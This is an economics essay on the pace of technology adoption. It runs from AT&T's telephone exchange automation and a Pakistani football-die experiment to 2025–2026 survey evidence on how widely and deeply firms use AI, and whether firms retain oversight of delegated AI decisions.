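In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) compared computers with electric power and urged economists to think in terms of long periods, but stressed that such transitions depend on what happens along the way. Ten years later, David and Wright warned readers not to expect computers to follow the same curve as electricity. The warning also applies to AI. The motor's 45 years included the time needed to build power stations, redesign machine tools and wear out a generation of factories, and a firm that rents AI over the internet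 does not have to wait for any of these.

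## Redesigning the organisation: telephone exchanges, computers and hidden investment

A firm that rents AI avoids the wait for new equipment, but it still has to fit the AI into its work. Fitting in a new machine can take decades, even for a rich company that wants it. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) dominated the US telephone business from the 1880s to the 1980s and made its own equipment. It installed its last automatic exchange nearly sixty years after its first.

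### Ninety years to replace the operator

In the early telephone system, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In large cities, a second operator usually had to complete the connection. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this job in 1889, reportedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. According to the Richmond Fed, Strowger offered the invention to AT&T's network of companies, the Bell System, which turned it down.

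AT&T opened its first automatic exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and its last on Santa Catalina Island, off California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used the company's archives to find out why it took so long to automate.

For much of the first thirty years, automatic equipment wasn't good enough. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it was no better than operators and saved little money. Machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. That part of the delay was due to product development, as when corn farmers had to wait for a suitable tractor.

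By then AT&T had a strong reason to automate. Q customers can form Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs, so a city with 45,000 telephones had more than a billion possible connections. As cities grew, each operator had to learn more exchanges, and calls passed through more operators. In the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its staff were operators. Its engineers expected machines to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%.

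But AT&T had built the rest of its business around operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. Telephones had no dials. Customers asked for an exchange by name followed by four digits, so AT&T had to print letters on the dial before anyone could dial the name. The company also had to rewire exchanges or move them to new buildings, issue new directories, hire mechanics, and teach the public to dial through newspapers, radio and short films at the cinema. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

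Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can hold up a machine. Each of a company's activities combines a task of its own with one task that all the activities share, such as connecting calls. Automating either task saves α/2 per unit, and doing both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, saves a further β. The cost of an activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do both tasks
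- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The cost is 0.80 by hand, 0.85 with only the shared task automated, and 0.50 with everything automated. Automating call switching alone would make the company worse off, even though automating everything would cut its running costs by more than a third. Since the company has to pay a fixed cost for every task it automates, it may sensibly do nothing for years and then change a great deal at once. We can't tell from the model how large β was at AT&T, but the model fits the company's long wait and the many changes it made together.

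### Large cities first

Once AT&T had worked out how to convert one exchange, it could repeat the procedure. Converting them all still took almost six decades, because the machines paid off much sooner in large cities than elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the conversion dates from old newspapers and company records.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share at least partly converted by 1940 |
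|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All smaller cities in the sample | 7% |

If the cost of connecting calls by hand rises with the number of possible connections, automating saves about a hundred times as much in a city with ten times as many customers. Automating small exchanges therefore had to wait until the machines improved or the towns grew. There were many small exchanges, because more than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

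AT&T was a regulated monopoly with few competitors to fear, which might explain why it automated slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let the company charge more when it invested in equipment, which should have encouraged automation. They also point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

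The ninety years from Strowger's invention to Santa Catalina also overstate how long the country took to rely on the machines. Dial service had reached 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, 21 years after Norfolk. That implies a growth rate (b) of about 0.12 a year, the same as for electric motors in factories. A fault in the automatic exchanges of the fifty largest cities would have been a national emergency long before Santa Catalina got dial service. A country could likewise come to rely on AI long before adoption is complete if the largest organisations adopt it first, since they often run the functions that everyone else depends on.

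In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half. This was less than the engineers had forecast for large cities, because callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The number of mechanics, clerks and managers grew.

### A cheaper die that workers did not want

AT&T's managers at least knew what the machine could do. In a smaller firm, the owner may have to ask the workers, who may have good reasons to say it doesn't work even if it does.

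Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, came across this problem in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die, which works like a pastry cutter. Atkin and colleagues invented a die that gets more pentagons out of each sheet and requires very few other changes to production. It lowered total costs by only about 1%, but profit margins in the industry averaged 8%, so it could raise a typical firm's profit by roughly a tenth.

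In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected it to catch on quickly. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The die worked, and one of the largest firms in the city, which hadn't been given one, had bought forty.

More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would earn less and the owner would keep the savings on leather. When Atkin and colleagues asked owners why they hadn't adopted the die, they most often cited resistance from employees. Some workers had misled the owners about its benefits. The firm with forty dies paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus rather than by the piece.

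To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded all the owners of the die's benefits. In about half the firms, they also explained to the owner the conflict over pay, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, each about a month's earnings, if they could show the owner that they had mastered the new die. Thirteen firms in each half had not yet adopted the die. Five of the 13 with the offer adopted it within six months. None of the other 13 did, though one adopted it in the following six months.

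The two payments came to $270, while the median firm could save about $413 a month. Owners could have made the same offer themselves and recovered the money in less than a month. Perhaps this had not occurred to them, or changing how they customarily paid people seemed more trouble than it was worth. Five of the thirteen firms turned down the researchers' money.

The numbers are small, but the result held up in statistical tests designed for small samples. The owners who got the offer also heard an explanation that the others did not, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the money from that of the advice. Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing the owners' attention to the die would not have been enough alone. Either way, a small change in how the firm was run brought into use a machine that had sat idle for over a year.

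The cutters had no reason to fear for their jobs, since the slower die needed slightly more cutting labour. Workers whom AI might replace have a much stronger motive to tell their employer that it doesn't work. But a salaried worker who uses AI to finish a report in half the time benefits from it, and may prefer not to tell their employer. Employers could therefore underestimate either AI's usefulness or how much their staff already rely on it.

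### Investment that the accounts leave out

Computers caused a similar problem in offices. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a well-known 2002 study by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which found that information technology, the organisation of work and workers' skills complement one another. Firms became more productive only when they invested in all three together. One change that complemented computers was letting lower-level staff make more decisions. For example, a chain of shops might install a system that shows each manager what sold that morning. If head office still fixes every order a month ahead, the managers can do little with the information.

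Such reorganisation creates intangible capital, which is complementary capital with no physical form, such as redesigned procedures and trained staff. It takes time and money to build, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission distorts measured productivity. Firms look less productive than they are while they are building intangible capital. Once that capital starts to raise output, their productivity growth is overstated. The J-curve is named after this dip and later rise.

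A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, five of them redesign how the firm works instead of making goods. Their redesign is worth as much as the goods they would have made, and afterwards the firm makes 102 units a year.

| Period | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
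| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 102 | 102 |

A statistician who counts only goods sees productivity fall by 5% and then rise by more than 7%. Most of the rise comes from the five workers returning to their old jobs. The other two units are the return on a redesign that reduced output by ten units in total. Because the accounts don't record that lost output as an investment, the gain appears to have no source.

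The two errors can cancel out. If a firm spent the same effort on redesign every year, the gains from past redesign would offset the output lost to current redesign, and its measured growth would be about right. The net error is largest when investment in a new technology is growing fast.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data. After they adjusted for the intangible capital that went with computer hardware and software, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures. That is the total gap that had built up by then, not extra growth each year.

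The size of the gap depends on how much intangible capital accompanies each computer, which nobody can observe directly. Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, used an earlier estimate that a dollar of computer hardware and software goes with about $12 of intangible capital. The adjustment for research and development was small, as one would expect, because firms have invested in it fairly steadily for decades.

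A J-curve describes how productivity is measured and does not prove that gains will come. Suppose the five workers' redesign is useless. Measured output still falls to 95 for two years and returns to 100 when they go back to making goods, so neither the dip nor the rebound shows that the redesign worked. A good redesign would raise output to 102, but nobody can see that gain in advance. If AI's effect on productivity is disappointing so far, firms may be building something valuable or wasting their money.

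Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence about how much control AI has. A firm changes who decides what in the same years that it rewrites its procedures around AI, so it could hand over a good deal of authority while its measured productivity is flat or falling.

### The J-curve in large American companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a J-curve among the large American companies in the S&P 500. They had a language model score each company's use of AI from 1 to 5, based on the passages about AI in its annual reports for 2016 to 2025. Annual reports are a better source than press releases because the law prohibits companies from making materially misleading statements in them. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, which meant AI was deeply embedded in the business, and another 10% scored 4.

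Profit margins followed a J-shape from the lowest scores to the highest. That fits the theory, since a company that pays staff to redesign its procedures usually has to record their wages as a cost immediately. But the theory is about productivity, and Yu and colleagues found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. Companies that used more AI also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on buildings and equipment.

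The J in profits is also weaker evidence than it looks. It plots profits against stages of adoption, not years, so it doesn't show how a typical company's profits change over time. Technology companies made up two thirds of those that scored 4 or 5. Meta, for example, scored 5, but it was very profitable long before the current AI boom. The high margins at the top of the scale may partly reflect which companies adopt AI most deeply, rather than what AI did for them. Yu and colleagues say that they are describing associations, not causes.

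### Does good management come first?

If AI needs intangible capital, firms that already have such capital should adopt AI sooner. Coyle and colleagues used surveys of British firms to test whether those with better-structured management in 2020 were more likely to use AI in their processes in 2023. The management score, from 0 to 1, covers how a firm solves problems, tracks performance, sets targets, and trains and promotes staff.

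A firm with a management score 0.16 higher, a fairly typical difference, was about four percentage points more likely to use AI. Just under a third of the 1,292 firms in the comparison used AI. Tracking performance and setting targets mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were also more likely to use AI, which resembles the earlier finding about computers. Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI.

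AI use in 2023 can't have improved the management scores, because Coyle and colleagues measured management three years earlier. They also compared firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. Some other difference could still explain both better management and AI use, such as an ambitious owner who likes targets and new technology. But if such owners bought more of everything, management should also have predicted the use of robots and specialised software, and it didn't.

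Coyle and colleagues offer another explanation for the contrast. AI was new in 2023, while three quarters of the firms already used cloud computing, so good management had less room to make a difference to cloud adoption. Good management might help firms adopt any new technology, but matter less once suppliers have made it easy to install. Firms that monitor their workers closely might also want AI to monitor them more.

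The effect is modest. Management and all the other characteristics together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI. Half of the firms that answered the question said AI did not apply to their business, and the comparison leaves them out. Some may have been right, but a badly managed firm might also fail to notice what AI could do for it.

### Remote work as preparation for AI

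Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, comes closer to showing a cause. Schubert proposes that adopting one technology can make the next one cheaper to adopt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, firms that let people work from home had to put their records online, improve their security and hire people who could manage scattered teams. When generative AI arrived, these firms already had some of what they needed to adopt it.

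A simple comparison would not establish this, because modern, well-run firms might take up both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushed firms towards remote work for reasons unrelated to AI. Some firms recruited in places where rival employers were likely to offer remote jobs, so they had to offer them too. Comparing firms under more and less of this pressure gives an estimate of the effect of remote work itself. As a check, Schubert repeated the analysis using the length of people's commutes before the pandemic instead, and got similar results.

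Where this pressure raised the share of remote jobs in a firm's advertisements by ten percentage points in 2021 and 2022, the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 rose by 0.4 points. A comparison of occupations within the same firm gave a rise of 0.7 points. These estimates are causal only if the pressure affected AI hiring solely through remote work. That could fail if, say, places with many remote jobs also had more people who knew how to use AI. Schubert controls for many characteristics of the firms, including their technology skills before the pandemic, and in some tests for the city. These controls make such a problem less likely but can't rule it out.

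A firm might also adopt AI because its last reorganisation failed, so preparation may not be the whole explanation. The effect was much larger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to make up for the lost productivity.

Job advertisements also measure hiring plans rather than use. They leave out employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone and firms that train existing staff. They don't show how much of a firm's work AI does or whether anyone checks it. But if Schubert is right about preparation, many firms had done part of the reorganising that AI requires before they had any AI to install. Forecasts based on the electric motor would then underestimate how quickly those firms adopt AI, because factory owners had done no such preparation.

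## How fast firms are adopting AI

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to the US Census Bureau, while a survey of executives put the share at 78%. Both figures are valid. They differ because the surveys asked different people different questions and added up the answers differently.

### Why the estimates range from 18% to 78%

The higher figure is the American result from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. A firm counted as a user if its executive ticked any technology on a list that ranged from text generation and image creation to robotics and self-driving vehicles. On average, 69% of firms counted as users, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text with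 large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but only 41% ticked it.

The lower figure comes from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given by about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and early 2026, and found that 18% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. Only around one in ten of the businesses surveyed replied, so the estimate is right only if those that didn't reply use AI at about the same rate.

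The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose sales staff wrote emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

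Adoption figures also depend on how a survey weights firms. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce. If only those large firms used AI, a survey that counted every firm once would report 0.9%, and one that weighted firms by their employees would report 56%. Yotzov and colleagues describe their American figure of 78% as a share of firms, but according to Allen it is weighted by employment, so it is closer to the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI.

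When the Census economists weight by employment, their figure rises only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between the surveys. This gives reason to doubt Allen's view that such differences in sampling and counting probably explain most of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the questions, the people who answered them, or the firms that chose to take part. A list of examples reminds an executive of uses that a general question would not. Someone filling in the Census form may think that only substantial use counts, or may not know what colleagues do. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

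*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on surveys of workers, found that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Some employers may not know that their workers use it. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function.

| What the figure counts (United States) | Date | Share | Source |
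|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each counted once | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | May 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Firms that use large language models, according to executives, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 | 54% | Allen |
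| Firms that use any AI on the list, according to executives, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

### Growth during 2026

The Census figure has kept rising, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the Bureau's release of 22 October, charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the average over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 staff and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

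A year earlier, the investment firm Apollo had published a chart of the same survey that seemed to show adoption falling among large companies. Figures from before and after the change of wording can't be compared directly. But large firms' use has risen steadily under the new question, so adoption evidently had not levelled off at the time of the dip.

Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed, summarising a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

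Executives expect few more firms to start using AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) covers a later round of the executive survey, from May to July 2026 in seven countries. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. If that is right, the share of firms using AI, as the executives measure it, is already near its maximum, and most of the remaining growth will be in how much work AI does. Firms in most of the countries even expected to use less generative AI, which is hard to take at face value given how fast some existing users are expanding their use.

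### How much of the work AI does

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. About 28% didn't use it at all, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. But British executives' average had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in under a year.

To measure how intensively workers use AI, Bick and colleagues showed them the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI for at least one task. But the highest adoption rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Many people therefore don't use AI even though they do almost the same work as someone who does. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow".

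Workers may come to use AI for more of their tasks. Those with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included a task that suits AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make the initial effort to learn to use AI for one clear benefit and don't have to repeat it for other tasks.

The Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI in 15 business functions, from finance to customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52%.

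Records from OpenAI suggest much faster growth among heavier users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. Total output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so existing customers supplied about half of the total growth.

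These firms are atypical, since the American public companies among them tend to be large and to spend heavily on research. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because a newer model may write a longer answer to the same question. Even so, the figures contrast sharply with the survey of workers, in which the average user's weekly hours with AI have been flat since late 2024.

Both trends can continue together. Time spent with AI is a reasonable measure of reliance while people use it for advice, but it becomes misleading once they start to delegate. Someone who gives a chatbot a whole assignment may report five minutes of use, while someone who asks it for advice all afternoon reports four hours, even though the AI has done far more of the work for the first person.

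### Effects on jobs and productivity

More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Their answers imply an average productivity gain of about 0.29% over those three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

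American firms told the Census Bureau much the same. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of them said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. Two years later the figure was 95.7%, and the few that reported a change were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found a larger effect on employment in Denmark. It tracked monthly employment at firms that first used AI in 2023, combining a government register of every wage payment with surveys by Denmark's statistics office, which kept asking firms about AI after the EU-wide survey dropped the question in 2022. The study projected each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far adopters and similar non-adopters departed from those projections. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11% further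 below trend than at non-adopters.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young graduates.

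Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. An owner who had already decided to keep the firm small might have adopted AI for that reason. The two groups followed almost identical trends before 2023, which counts against explanations based on a long-standing difference between them. But if owners changed their plans in 2023, the result would look the same as an effect of AI.

Executives could easily miss this effect. If a firm that would have grown to 40 people stops at 34, nobody has lost a job, and an executive might well report that AI has had no effect on employment. The Danish adopters had also been using AI for longer than most firms, since 15% of Danish firms used it in 2023, against 43% in 2025. The effect was too small to see in national employment because the adopters that shrank relative to trend employ so few people.

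American executives expect the opposite pattern. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by two regional Federal Reserve banks in which larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller firms expected modest growth. The survey also found adoption "widespread but shallow". The Danish figures deserve more weight as evidence of what has happened so far because they record wages that firms paid, though they come from one small country.

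AI's effect on American productivity so far appears to be small, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that productivity had not clearly grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity did grow faster in industries that used more AI, but that this explained little of the national increase.

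AI developers' revenue has grown quickly in the same period. Carollo and colleagues report that these companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, even though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A few kinds of customer may account for much of that revenue. Allen suggests that demand from a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify much of the investment in AI.

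Workers report that AI saves them time, but even real savings can be hard to find in national data while use is light. Stepler (2026), in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, reports that about a third of those who had used AI in the past week said it helped them finish tasks one to two hours faster. In late 2024, people who used generative AI at work estimated that it saved them 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% of all work hours once non-users were included. If 45% of workers used AI, the same saving per user would come to 2.4%. A gain of that size would be spread over several years and reduced by any saved time that people didn't use for more work, so it could easily be hard to distinguish from other causes of growth. The weak productivity figures could also be the early dip of a J-curve.

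### How AI compares with earlier technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The lag ends when a country first uses the technology, which can be long before most of its people do. By this measure, language models spread almost at once. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed the use of Anthropic's Claude in more than 150 countries in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

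*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2018) separates when countries adopted a technology from how much they used it. Over two centuries, the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies shrank, but the gap in how much they used them widened. AI may be following the same pattern. Appel and colleagues found that Singapore's share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times.

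Workers have started using generative AI on the job only somewhat faster than they started using computers, which are the best comparison. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) modelled its questions on a government survey from 1984. In that year, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of American workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI.

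The lead is larger when private use is included. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, whereas the internet had reached 20% after two years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Price explains part of the difference. Computers were expensive and the internet required a modem, but anyone who already has a computer and internet access can use a chatbot for free. AI's fast start therefore depended a good deal on the earlier, slower spread of computers and the internet.

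The Census figures for November 2025 and October 2026 imply a growth rate (b) of about 0.5 a year if every firm eventually uses AI, so the share of firms using it would take about nine years to climb from 10% to 90%. Electric motors' share of factory power took about 37 years to make the same climb. The share of factories that owned at least one motor must have risen sooner, so the AI figures are not comparable with the electric motor's 45 years.

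The nearest AI equivalent to electric motors' share of factory power is the share of work hours that AI assists. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that this share was between 1% and 7% in the United States in late 2024. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, some 16 years after manufacturers first used them. AI seems to have reached a similar level in about two years. Even this comparison overstates AI's adoption, because a motor supplied all the power for the machines it drove, while a person still works the whole of an AI-assisted hour.

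### What the figures reveal about control

These surveys mostly don't ask whether a firm could still do the work without AI, or whether anyone checks the AI's decisions. The Census survey also leaves out the armed forces and government departments.

Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August. They used a newer model to classify the later conversations, but still found a significant rise when they repeated the analysis with an older one. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of uses involved automation, compared with about half in the chat app. But a firm can delegate a task and keep the decision that depends on it. A company might have AI summarise ten thousand invoices without supervision while a clerk still decides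 which ones to pay.

In the Census survey, 66% of firms that used AI said it only helped with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI was least common in distribution, production and sourcing. In the task survey by Bick and colleagues, nobody reported using generative AI to inspect electrical systems for defects or to maintain medical equipment, though some tasks had as few as 20 answers.

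Fear of liability makes some companies cautious about AI. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, reports that banks worry about having to pay if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies are stopping activities they think they might be liable for.

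The imaginary pump maker that handed its purchasing to AI in four stages would tell the Census Bureau at every stage that it used AI for sourcing. The survey would not show when the directors lost the power to overrule the AI.

Employment figures indirectly indicate whether firms could still go back to working without AI. Only 2% of American firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, so few can have lost that ability by replacing staff. Smaller Danish firms that adopted AI may be losing it more slowly, because they have kept most of their experienced staff but hire fewer beginners in the jobs most exposed to AI. Such a firm could still go back until the people who know the old way of working retire, which may take years.

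## Whether capable AI can remove its own barriers to adoption

Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to do the work of adopting them, such as redesigning factories around electric motors or teaching people to drive tractors, and this took a long time. With AI, much of the equivalent work is reading, writing and programming. It includes finding out how a firm does things, rewriting old software so that it can exchange data with the new system, and training the staff. If a capable AI system could do most of this itself, every improvement in AI would also lower the cost of adopting it, and motors and tractors would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

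The first signs that AI can remove these barriers are in software. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits the new models with helping the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Such moves from an old system to a new one are a common reason integration takes years. But these engineers work for an AI developer and know its models well, whereas a hospital or a water company has few people like them.

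### A worker that fits the job as it is

Some researchers expect AI to make most integration unnecessary. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports their prediction that advanced AI could serve as a "drop-in remote worker". As with a new remote employee, a firm would give the system an email account and access to its files, a manager would explain the job, and the system would learn the rest by reading documents and asking colleagues. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, in a discussion of the normal-technology essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs around the machine.

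A drop-in worker, like the electric motor that turned the old belts and shafts at Taftville, would be easy to install but might do little beyond saving wages until the firm reorganised. It would also have the authority that came with the job. If a purchasing clerk could spend $10,000 without approval, the firm might give the AI the same account and limit without discussing how much an AI should be able to spend.

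Tawil lists several obstacles. A large company's data is scattered across dozens of programs, often in incompatible or incomplete form. Workers pick up skills and relationships over years of apprenticeship, and current models don't learn from each day's feedback as a person does. AI could sort out the data. The other obstacles are weaknesses of the AI itself, which better models might overcome but have not yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch studies AI for a living, so the models probably didn't fall short because its staff were unfamiliar with the technology.

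### New firms in place of slow ones

A firm that never adapts to AI could lose its customers to one built around AI from the start. Tawil reports that new companies are trying this in law, banking and commercial insurance. They have no old procedures to replace and no long-serving staff to persuade. Similarly, a manufacturer with an empty site could choose unit drive when the owner of a working steam-powered mill could not justify switching to it.

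Some experimental evidence suggests that this advantage is large. Researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen early-stage start-ups in ways to use AI. Tawil reports that these start-ups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Early-stage companies earn little, so the difference may amount to a few customers each. But the start-ups without the training could presumably buy the same AI. They lacked knowledge of what to do with it, which is cheap to teach and which an AI adviser might be able to supply.

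Even a large advantage takes time to change a whole industry. Suppose AI-built firms start with 1% of a market, or one sale for every 99 by older firms, and that ratio doubles each year. They would take between six and seven years to match the older firms' sales. If the ratio grew by 50% a year instead, they would take more than eleven.

The newcomers also have to be free to enter the market. Second Thoughts mentions firms that might ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and countries that have few rules. Uber could start with drivers who already owned cars, but a new bank needs a licence before it can take deposits. It is therefore hard for AI-built firms to take on many critical functions, such as banking and running electricity grids.

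### The cost of the last mile

In early 2024, fitting AI to a particular job looked too expensive for most firms. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, which is AI that recognises what is in an image. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate it would have to be, and compared its cost with the workers' pay. Automation would have been cost-effective for work that accounted for only 23% of the pay for these tasks.

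A small bakery shows why the figure was so low. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year by automating the checks. Svanberg and colleagues put the engineering cost of a custom system at $1.765 million, plus about $243,000 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at their 5% discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing power. On these estimates, a firm would need about 220 bakers to break even.

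Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, compares this customisation to the last stretch of a telephone or utility network, which also needs many customers to cover its cost. In Svanberg and colleagues' estimates, sharing a system among more firms mattered more than making it cheaper. The share of pay worth automating rose only to 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, but to 88% when they assumed that one system could do a given task for the entire economy.

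They doubted that this sharing would happen soon. Selling one service to thousands of firms is slow, and firms may refuse to hand over their data. They also suspected that progress in general-purpose models would slow as training costs grew.

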